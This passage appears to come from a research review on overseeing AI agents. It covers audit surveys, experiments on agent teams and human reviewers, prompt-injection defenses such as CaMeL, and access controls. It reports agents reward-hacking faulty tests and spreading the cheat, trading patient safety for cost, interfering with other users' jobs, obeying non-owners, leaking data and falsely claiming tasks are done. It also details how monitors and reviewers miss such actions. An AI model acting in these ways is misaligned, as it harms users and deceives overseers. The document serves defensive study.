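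Surveys also found gaps in auditing. Dimensional Research surveyed 353 IT professionals for *AI Agents: The New Attack Surface* (2025), commissioned by the identity software company SailPoint. Only 52% said their company could track and audit the data its agents used or shared. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 professionals for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the identity company Strata. Only 28% said they could trace an agent's actions back to a responsible person in every environment.

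All three sponsors sell products for the problem they measured, which gives them a reason to ask questions that make the problem look large and to publicize the most alarming answers. Teleport's 70% has a sampling error of only about six points either way, but it could be off by much more because of who agreed to answer and what they understood by "more access."

Self-reports can also miss problems, because a security leader who doesn't know what an agent's credential allows cannot report that it allows too much. The surveys are therefore more reliable as evidence that excess access and poor records are common among companies like those surveyed than as evidence of exact percentages.

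SailPoint's most quoted figure, that 80% of companies had seen their agents take unintended actions, needs particular care because it counts companies in which this had ever happened. If each run has a probability p of going wrong independently, the chance of at least one bad run in n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A company with 1,000 runs has an 80% chance of at least one failure even if only about one run in 620 goes wrong. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show whether agents fail constantly or seldom.

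Teleport also reported that 76% of companies whose AI had too much access had suffered an incident, compared with 17% of those that enforced least privilege. Narrower access may well have prevented some incidents, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference it explains. A company that has had an incident is more likely to investigate and discover that access was too broad, and companies that enforce least privilege probably take other precautions too.

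Usage records avoid the problem of self-report. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so some had replaced step-by-step approval with watching for trouble. However, the records don't show whether users understood what they were watching.

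### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks acceptably. Singh is the researcher who criticized OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed, then average across the group. When the team reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used the data from a single fly to represent the whole group. Because that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed an automatic check of the output.

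The evidence was in the record, but recognizing the failure required knowing that the laboratory does the calculation for each fly separately, and why. A monitor looking for forbidden actions would have had nothing to flag, because the agent broke no access rule and the code ran without an error.

Another task involved labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked a graph of the left and right legs. The two should alternate when a fly walks, so he could see at a glance whether the analysis had gone badly wrong. He also described an error the graph might not reveal. One programming language numbers the first frame of a video 0 and another numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame while the graph still looks plausible.

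Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they already know enough about the agent, can see enough of its work and have enough control over it. The scientists knew their subject unusually well, could inspect outputs, logs and traces, and could choose the tasks and conditions. But they examined each run only after it had ended. That works when the worst result is a bad graph that somebody can redo, but it would have been too late to protect Lemkin's database.

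Reading everything during a run is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A person would need about half an hour to read them. Passi and Singh therefore want designers to show users a few signals that matter for the task, as Ryo's graph did, instead of a longer log. But someone has to know beforehand which signals matter, and the frame-numbering error shows how this can be difficult.

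They also warn that a user can become a "moral crumple zone," a person who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. Amazon's engineer may be an example. The company called the outage user error but also said the permissions were broader than expected. Kiro normally asks for approval, but this would have offered limited protection if the engineer did not know how much the role allowed.

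The fieldwork shows how failures escape attention but not how often, because the published cases come from one laboratory and from tasks designed to test agents. The scientists were assessing whether the agents had worked properly, so they had the time and a reason to keep checking even when the answer was correct. An employee who uses an agent to save time has less time and less reason to check, and would probably have accepted the result from the single fly.

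## Experiments on agent teams and human reviewers

Incidents and fieldwork show how failures happen, but they rarely show which change would have prevented one. Researchers can test this in experiments by giving the same model the same task and changing only how a team of agents divides the work, or by showing one dangerous request to a thousand reviewers and counting how many stop it.

### Teams in which nobody owns the result

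In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each discharged one, the average would be at least $1,445. The agents had to favor one goal, and the researchers measured their choice by the share of sepsis cases the program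 caught.

The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. To measure it, they had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it miss sick patients, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether agents passed the problem to somebody else or argued that it needed no fixing, and it had to support each finding with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program less often than single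 agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they discovered.

Across all five models, single agents' programs caught a share of cases 24 percentage points higher than teams' programs did. When the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap. This does not prove they caused it, because the researchers assigned the team structure but not the behaviors. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each program's results, which may have affected the behaviors it identified.

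Some changes to the team helped much more than others:

| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share of gain linked to testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made each coder more cautious without making anyone test more.

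Only the two measures together worked reliably across models. Having agents review one another's code did not work reliably, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system.

Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that balanced readership against misinformation. Testing, discovery and repair accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically reliable. The lead and specification together still closed about two-thirds of the gap on average, but a lead alone barely helped. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points.

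All these models belong to Anthropic's Claude family. The experiments build on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found across 12 tasks that teams met business goals better than single agents did but followed ethical rules less well.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn from their teammates to break a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent is counted once for each round it worked. Vaid recorded the design, sample size and main comparisons before each experiment, so he could not choose them to suit the results.

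Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the faulty test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test.

When agents running on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When he added that sentence to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the teams' instructions, 4 of 68 cheated.

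Seeing a teammate cheat successfully had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw in the record that a teammate had cheated and the work had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

In one experiment, cheating spread between AI agents even though an AI reviewer caught nearly all of it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated. The reviewer made so few mistakes that a better one could hardly have changed the outcome.

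Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test before anything marked the cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterward.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. That comparison may exaggerate the neighbors' influence, because a problem that tempts many agents to cheat also gives them more cheating neighbors. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence of that influence.

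The evidence on how long the habit lasts is less clear. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Most of the experiments used one model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

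### Separate agents and a shared resource

Agents in one company may also work for different people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four shared resources: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for adding code before a deadline.

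In the computing task, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more work done overnight than the budget allowed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

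Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A company that measured only the total value of completed work could therefore mistake the interference for good coordination.

Sharing information did not always lead teams to act on it. Some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls. Firmer instructions about booking and acting on information raised the teams' success rate across the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

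The best remedy depended on the failure. A team lead improved results in the computing task, where somebody had to set priorities. In the group orders, letting only a lead check out worked about as well as rerunning failed cases, because the problem was that agents placed orders before reading their messages. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs met the user's request, compared with 46% of plain reruns.

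### What tests of single agents leave out

Testing one agent alone cannot reveal what happens when several agents respond to one another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an example in which nine agents each had to choose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. All nine could see evidence that the first service had worked. If all nine chose it, they completed only six jobs, whereas a seven-to-two split would have completed eight. Each agent had made a reasonable choice, so testing it alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

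A good score for a single agent also doesn't predict how large the loss will be in a team, as Mythos Preview's opposite results on the two software tasks show. Companies need to test the arrangement they plan to use, including its shared records, division of work and number of agents.

A monitor that read the whole team's activity could catch some of these failures. The transcripts in the sepsis task showed whether anyone had run the finished program, and Vaid's reviewer recognized nearly every cheat. Because the evidence existed, these failures are mostly gaps in coverage and response.

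A missing test is still hard for a monitor to judge, since an agent might run the test later. But if a company requires the test before release, a monitor can block any release that lacks it. The check on unread messages worked the same way. This approach requires someone to know beforehand which step matters, and completing a test does not ensure that anyone will act on a bad result.

When cheating spreads between agents, the monitor must also keep other agents from learning from the cheats it rejects. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help. In the computing task, a monitor could easily detect idle agents, but it would need to know all the users' priorities to tell whether the right jobs were running. None of these studies tested a live monitor of a whole team, and Paliskara and colleagues leave that to future research.

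### Why people miss rare harm

Monitors often pass their alarms to people, who are poor at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had learned to give up sooner because there was usually nothing to find. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

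People also check a machine less carefully when it usually works. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on this habit, called automation complacency. In one, people performed other tasks by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. The review found complacency among experts as well as beginners, mainly when other work competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice did not cure it.

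A monitor for AI agents can easily create both conditions. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 actions, it catches 0.95 harmful actions on average and raises about 100 false alarms. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

false alarms per harmful action caught = f(1 − p) / (dp)

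Here, a reviewer would see about 105 false alarms for each real one. At two minutes per alarm, that is about three and a half hours of review for each real alarm. Perfect detection would reduce the number of false alarms per real one only to 100, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about 10.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, which is close to the lowest target rate in the X-ray experiment. If the reviewer also missed 30% of the real alarms, the monitor and reviewer together would catch about 67% of harmful actions, compared with the 95% the monitor would flag. The 30% is only an illustration, because reading an agent's trace is different from searching an image. But a monitor's detection rate is clearly a poor guide to how much harm the company will stop.

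The formula gives about 48 false alarms per catch with the error rates Anthropic measured for the second model in its coding product. Most of these do not need to reach a person, because the product first prompts the agent to find a safer way to continue.

### Approving what an agent asks to do

Many coding agents ask a person for permission before they act. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests, up from 93% in an earlier report. The company took this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read, because if only one request in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them.

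Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the company's second model blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared.

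The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own data at risk, so people protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People without software backgrounds also have trouble supervising agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. But 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have found useful. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%, which still includes approvals of requests to read private messages and delete an old work record.

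When people set rules in advance, only 40% of excessive actions were blocked, compared with 60% when people decided everything case by case. Participants setting rules could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases, then approved 67% of the excessive requests that reached them. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

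Professionals who review code carefully do not always review an agent's actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users encounter more problems and also approve more requests.

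Approval requests can lack the information users need to make a good decision. For example, a user who sees only a command that starts a program cannot tell what the program will delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes part of the problem to user review in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

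### Agents with real tools and many users

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service, long-term memory and unrestricted shell access on isolated machines. They could also change their own instructions.

The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent tried to protect a secret by disabling its own email program, without properly checking whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

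A monitor that reads only an agent's report would accept a false claim of success, while one that inspects the system could detect it. Whether an agent obeyed the wrong person is harder to judge unless the monitor has a reliable record of who may instruct the agent. The study shows that such failures can happen with broad access and determined testers, but not how often they happen. The researchers also describe attempts that failed.

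*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) later mapped the eleven cases to a set of runtime controls. The system it describes estimates whether an agent's behavior has drifted, whether its decisions treat groups unequally, and whether a series of ordinary actions forms a harmful pattern. It allows an action only when the evidence that the agent can act correctly outweighs the estimated hidden risk by a set margin.

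The mapping is a judgment about which control should cover which failure. Marín and Chaudhary did not run the controls against the cases and left measurement to later work. They chose the three kinds of risk partly because these covered failures already in the literature, including these eleven, so the good coverage is largely a result of that choice. A fair test would use new failures and count false alarms.

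### How far the results apply to companies

The team experiments put agents in situations that may be rare in ordinary work. Agents could not meet both sepsis goals, and no program could pass Vaid's faulty test without cheating. This makes bad choices easy to observe, but probably also more common than in a company, where a person might change the goal or fix the test. But companies do sometimes create these conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board and spent most of their discussion on tasks that no model had solved.

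The simulated teams also lacked human colleagues, whereas a hospital would normally have people test a sepsis program before using it. Every team in the sepsis experiment used a single model. On the other hand, the safety lead in these experiments had the duty to act and permission to change any file from the start. An employee with the same title may not have that authority.

Reviewers in companies know their systems better than paid testers do and have more to lose, but they also have deadlines. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

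The direction of these effects is therefore more likely to carry over than their size. A company could measure the size for itself by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and recording how many reviewers reject it. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to baggage scans.

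## Limiting what an agent can do: permissions and system design

Monitors miss some harmful actions, and the people who review alarms miss others. Other controls limit the damage from these missed actions by narrowing what the agent's credential can access, capping how often the agent can act, or making its actions easier to undo.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege and denying access by default among its eight principles for designing secure systems. Under the second principle, designers list what to permit rather than what to forbid. If they forget a permission, a legitimate task fails and a user complains, but a forgotten prohibition causes no trouble until somebody does what it should have forbidden. Anthropic's list of prohibitions for the model that sent the false police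 tip had such a gap.

Least privilege also guards against the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the accident that gave the problem its name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so staff had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

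The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. It had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when staff added the permission, which makes the permission a latent condition. His remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file because the customer had none.

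A support agent with a broad credential is in the same position as the compiler. A customer who writes in about somebody else's account has no authority over that account, but the agent does.

### What narrower access is worth

Suppose the broadband provider's support agent serves one region, its credential lets it access the records of all 10,000 customers there, and a faulty action damages every record it can access. If the agent can access n records and a monitor stops a share d of faulty actions, the expected number of records damaged per faulty action is (1 − d) × n.

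| Records the credential reaches | No monitor | Monitor that stops 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

With broad access, the monitor would have to stop 99.99% of faulty actions to do as well as the narrow credential does alone.

The result depends heavily on assuming that a faulty action damages everything within reach, but most mistakes do less damage. If a share q of faulty actions hits all 10,000 records and the rest hit one, broad access with the monitor harms 0.05 × (10,000q + 1 − q) records on average. This is less than 1 when q is below about 1 in 526. A company whose agent seldom makes sweeping mistakes could do better on average with the monitor alone than with narrow access alone, though it could still lose all 10,000 records at once. Using both controls harms 0.05 records on average, whatever q is.

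The calculation also assumes that the agent takes as many faulty actions with either credential, that the monitor catches large and small ones equally well, and that the narrow credential opens the right customer's record. It counts harm per faulty action, but the same fault can recur. A fault that recurred on all 500 of a day's tickets would damage 500 records even with narrow access. The monitor would reduce this to 25 if its misses were independent, but it would miss all 500 if it could not detect that fault.

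### Access for one task at a time

The broadband provider's database offered no narrow credential, but the provider could put a small program between the agent and the database. The program would hold the broad credential and let the agent read or change only the record of the customer on the current ticket. The ticket system would have to identify that customer, because if the agent did so, the program would become another confused deputy.

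This removes the latent condition that every run can reach every customer. But it requires software that somebody must write, test and update whenever the agent's job changes.

Many agents, unlike those that handle support tickets, get requests that nobody has planned for. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that writes permissions for each request. Before work starts, a model given only the user's request and a vetted list of tools specifies which tools the agent may use, with what values and how many times. A fixed program then checks each call. If the user asked for one payment of $100 to a named recipient, the program blocks a payment to anyone else or a second identical payment. Text that the agent reads while working can supply a value, such as the amount on a bill, but can't add a permission.

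Li and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with hostile instructions planted in some of the material. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On another benchmark, whose attacks unfold over many steps, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without the system. The design also depends on correct labels for what each tool does and which of its inputs are sensitive.

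### Short-lived and separate credentials

Access that remains after a task ends, and that nobody remembers granting, is another latent condition. Credentials that expire after an hour remove it. If each agent has its own credential, a company can see which agent did what and cut off one without stopping the others.

If the service that issues these credentials fails, every agent stops, and an intruder who controls it can issue any credential. Expiry can also interrupt work. Saltzer and Schroeder noted the same difficulty with withdrawing access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may be very disruptive. For agents that run for weeks, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a standing grant that the owner can revoke and that is subject to the current rules each time the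 agent runs.

Separate credentials do not separate agents that can all write to the same service, as OpenAI found in July.

### Separating tests from live systems

An agent under test should have no route to live systems or outside networks. This guards against forgotten connections, like the one that let Anthropic's models reach real companies. Replit removes a similar route in ordinary work by separating development databases from live ones.

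Separation requires a company to pay for a second environment and keep it similar to the first. Tests become less realistic because they use imitations of real customers and outside services. A company can also easily believe its environments are separate when they are not. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that normal use seldom involves trying improper access routes, so it does not reveal them. They concluded that protection mechanisms should be small and simple enough to inspect line by line.

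### Making actions reversible

If one action can destroy the only copy of something, the company depends on that action never happening. Backups remove this dependence, provided that the agent's credential cannot change or delete them. They require storage, and restoring one loses the work done since it was made. At the broadband provider, the faulty merges continued for three weeks, so restoring a backup from before they began would also undo the agent's correct work on about 10,500 tickets. A history of changes to each record would cost more to keep, but would let the provider repair only the damaged records.

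Another approach is to delay the permanent effect. The agent can mark a record as deleted and leave the actual deletion to a separate process a month later, though this means keeping data that somebody wanted deleted. Neither method helps with disclosure, because a company cannot take back an email that a stranger has read.

### Spending and rate limits

Without a limit, an agent can repeat a mistake as fast as the computer allows. A rate limit caps the damage per hour, and a budget caps the total, which matters when nobody responds. If the provider's database had limited the agent's credential to 60 changes an hour, it would still have allowed 3,600 changes in the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, more than the 3,000 records that the script overwrote. A budget of 1,500 changes that only a person could renew would have covered an ordinary weekend's tickets and stopped the script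 halfway. On a busy weekend, however, legitimate work would use up the budget, and customers would wait until somebody renewed it. The database has to enforce the limit because the script bypassed the interface where the monitors ran.

Limits also have to survive delegation, when one agent gives part of its work to another. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, represents an agent's authority as a set of resources R, action types A, data classes D and forbidden combinations of actions X. When an agent with authority S₁ delegates to one whose role permits S₂, the second agent receives

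S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent that receives delegated work gets only the resources, actions and data that both sets of permissions allow, and it inherits every prohibition from either set. Any budget already spent also counts against its own. Since neither its resources nor its remaining budget can exceed those of the agent above it, Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never grows as work passes down the chain.

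Muruaga tested the design by inserting the harmful call directly into each run, so the results did not depend on the model resisting attacks. On AgentDojo, data theft fell to zero from a rate of 75% to 100%, depending on the kind of task. Requiring actions to fit the declared task reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and harmful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Task completion was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another. The guarantee about combinations holds only if somebody has listed every dangerous combination.

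### A second approval for irreversible acts

A company can require a second person to approve irreversible acts, so that no single identity can complete one. Saltzer and Schroeder already mentioned files that change only if two users agree. In an example from *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction to pay goes out only after the required approval.

Software outside the agent has to enforce the approval. Muruaga points out that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" cannot replace this enforcement, because the model can fail to follow it, as Lemkin's agent failed to follow his freeze. Requiring approval delays the work and takes up the approver's attention. Since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, a second approval probably works best when requests are rare and show exactly what will change.

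### CaMeL and the designs that followed

In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows hostile instructions contained in an email, web page or other material it reads. This is a modern version of the confused deputy problem, since the attacker uses the agent's authority. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that keeps the user's instructions separate from everything else the agent reads.

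*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. Another model reads the untrusted material and can return information, such as an email address, but has no tools. Separate software runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people allowed to see it. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against a policy that the company has to write. Hostile text can therefore corrupt a value or influence which of the planned steps runs, but it cannot add a step. The policy has to deal with corrupted values.

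*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests were less favorable. In Li and colleagues' test with Qwen3-max, CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. They measured its running-time overhead at 12.95 times, compared with 1.63 times for ToolFence. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's design completed 59. Both tests come from researchers promoting a rival system, and adapting a system to a new setup can make it perform worse.

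*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that extends CaMeL and also substantially lowers task success. On a benchmark of professional tasks for agent teams, success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the data first.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not in general protect a team, because the separation between instructions and data can break down when one agent hands work to another. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, maintains that separation during handovers. In a version of AgentDojo they adapted for teams, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, the extension lowered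 scores by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the successful attacks were against two older models, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. They warn against relying on that result, since determined attackers elsewhere have succeeded against every leading model tested.

None of these tests with teams used a policy. Policies have benefits, but they may also stop an agent from completing many of its tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks are on. They also found cases in which private information could escape CaMeL's labels, and built a programming language for agents with a computer-checked proof that its labels track such flows. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all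 but two of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeL checks its policy as each step runs, so a plan to investigate an alert and then disconnect a machine may fail only at the end because it lacks an approval. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, addresses this wasted work by examining the whole plan before any tool runs. If a path through the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back so the model can add the missing step. CaMeLoT can also check that a plan eventually closes every ticket it opens, which a monitor that can only halt a run cannot enforce. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects safe plans.

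### Policies proved before use

These designs assume that the company knows what each tool does, but a shell command can start any program. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests. It records which files the command touched and what it tried to send, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It also labels files, so if an agent copies sensitive data into a report, Tether blocks an upload of the report that it would have allowed before the copy.

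Tether is itself a runtime monitor, but its designers can prove properties of its policy before any agent runs. They used Lean, a proof-checking language, to show that their 24 rules satisfy seven requirements, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proof covers every sequence of allowed actions, of any length, but not the part of Tether that works out what a command did. When the researchers set an agent to attack the system, it succeeded 40% of the time at first, and not at all after they fixed the gaps it revealed.

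On two benchmarks of coding and system administration, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. On the same runs, the second model from Anthropic's coding product caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When that model also received Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs.

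The comparison favors Tether because it excludes runs that Tether cannot model, such as those using databases or background programs. The researchers also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may make more mistakes on new work. They set the labels for each task from its description, which assumes somebody knows in advance which files are sensitive and which sites the agent needs. A proof shows that the rules meet the stated requirements, but the company still has to choose the right ones. If the support agent had the same 4.7% error rate, about 23 of its 500 daily tickets would need a person's help.

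### When the agent needs more access

The access an agent will need is often hard to predict. To reply to an email with a file from a shared drive, an agent may have to search the drive and open several files, and a permission list written beforehand can easily omit one of these steps. In ToolFence, the agent can request the missing permission, and a separate model approves or refuses it. This lets the task continue, but it again relies on a fallible model to judge the cases that nobody foresaw. For high-stakes access, a company might prefer to let the task fail and have a person review it.

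Narrow access makes agents less useful, as the benchmarks show. The loss varies so much between designs that a company should measure it on its own tasks. The loss is probably small for the support agent, which needs only one customer's record to answer a ticket. It is larger for an agent used mainly to connect information from many places. Such an agent could have broad read access but narrow write access, although it could still disclose what it reads.

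Exceptions also accumulate. At Tymshare, each new clause permitting a program to open a file created security problems in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last version of the rule that Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for the Linux operating system, took about five years to develop. An expiry date on every exception would slow the growth, because someone would have to request each exception again to keep it.

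### Auditing permissions

A permission audit compares what each credential allows with what the agent's work requires. Unlike a behavior monitor, an audit could have found the support agent's overly broad credential before the agent handled its first ticket. But it cannot detect an agent misusing a permission that its work requires.

An auditor has to ask who can open a file today and also, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, whether a user can change who has access or who may make such changes. Simple rules make these questions easier to answer, although no method can answer them for every system. Logs of past use help identify permissions that an agent has never used. Removing all of them would be a mistake, because an agent may need some only once a year, such as the right to restore a backup.

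Excess access can also go unnoticed between audits. If it appears at a random time and the company audits every 90 days, it lasts 45 days on average, long enough for the support agent to handle 22,500 tickets. Software can find it sooner by comparing the settings with an approved list every hour, but somebody must still keep the list correct.

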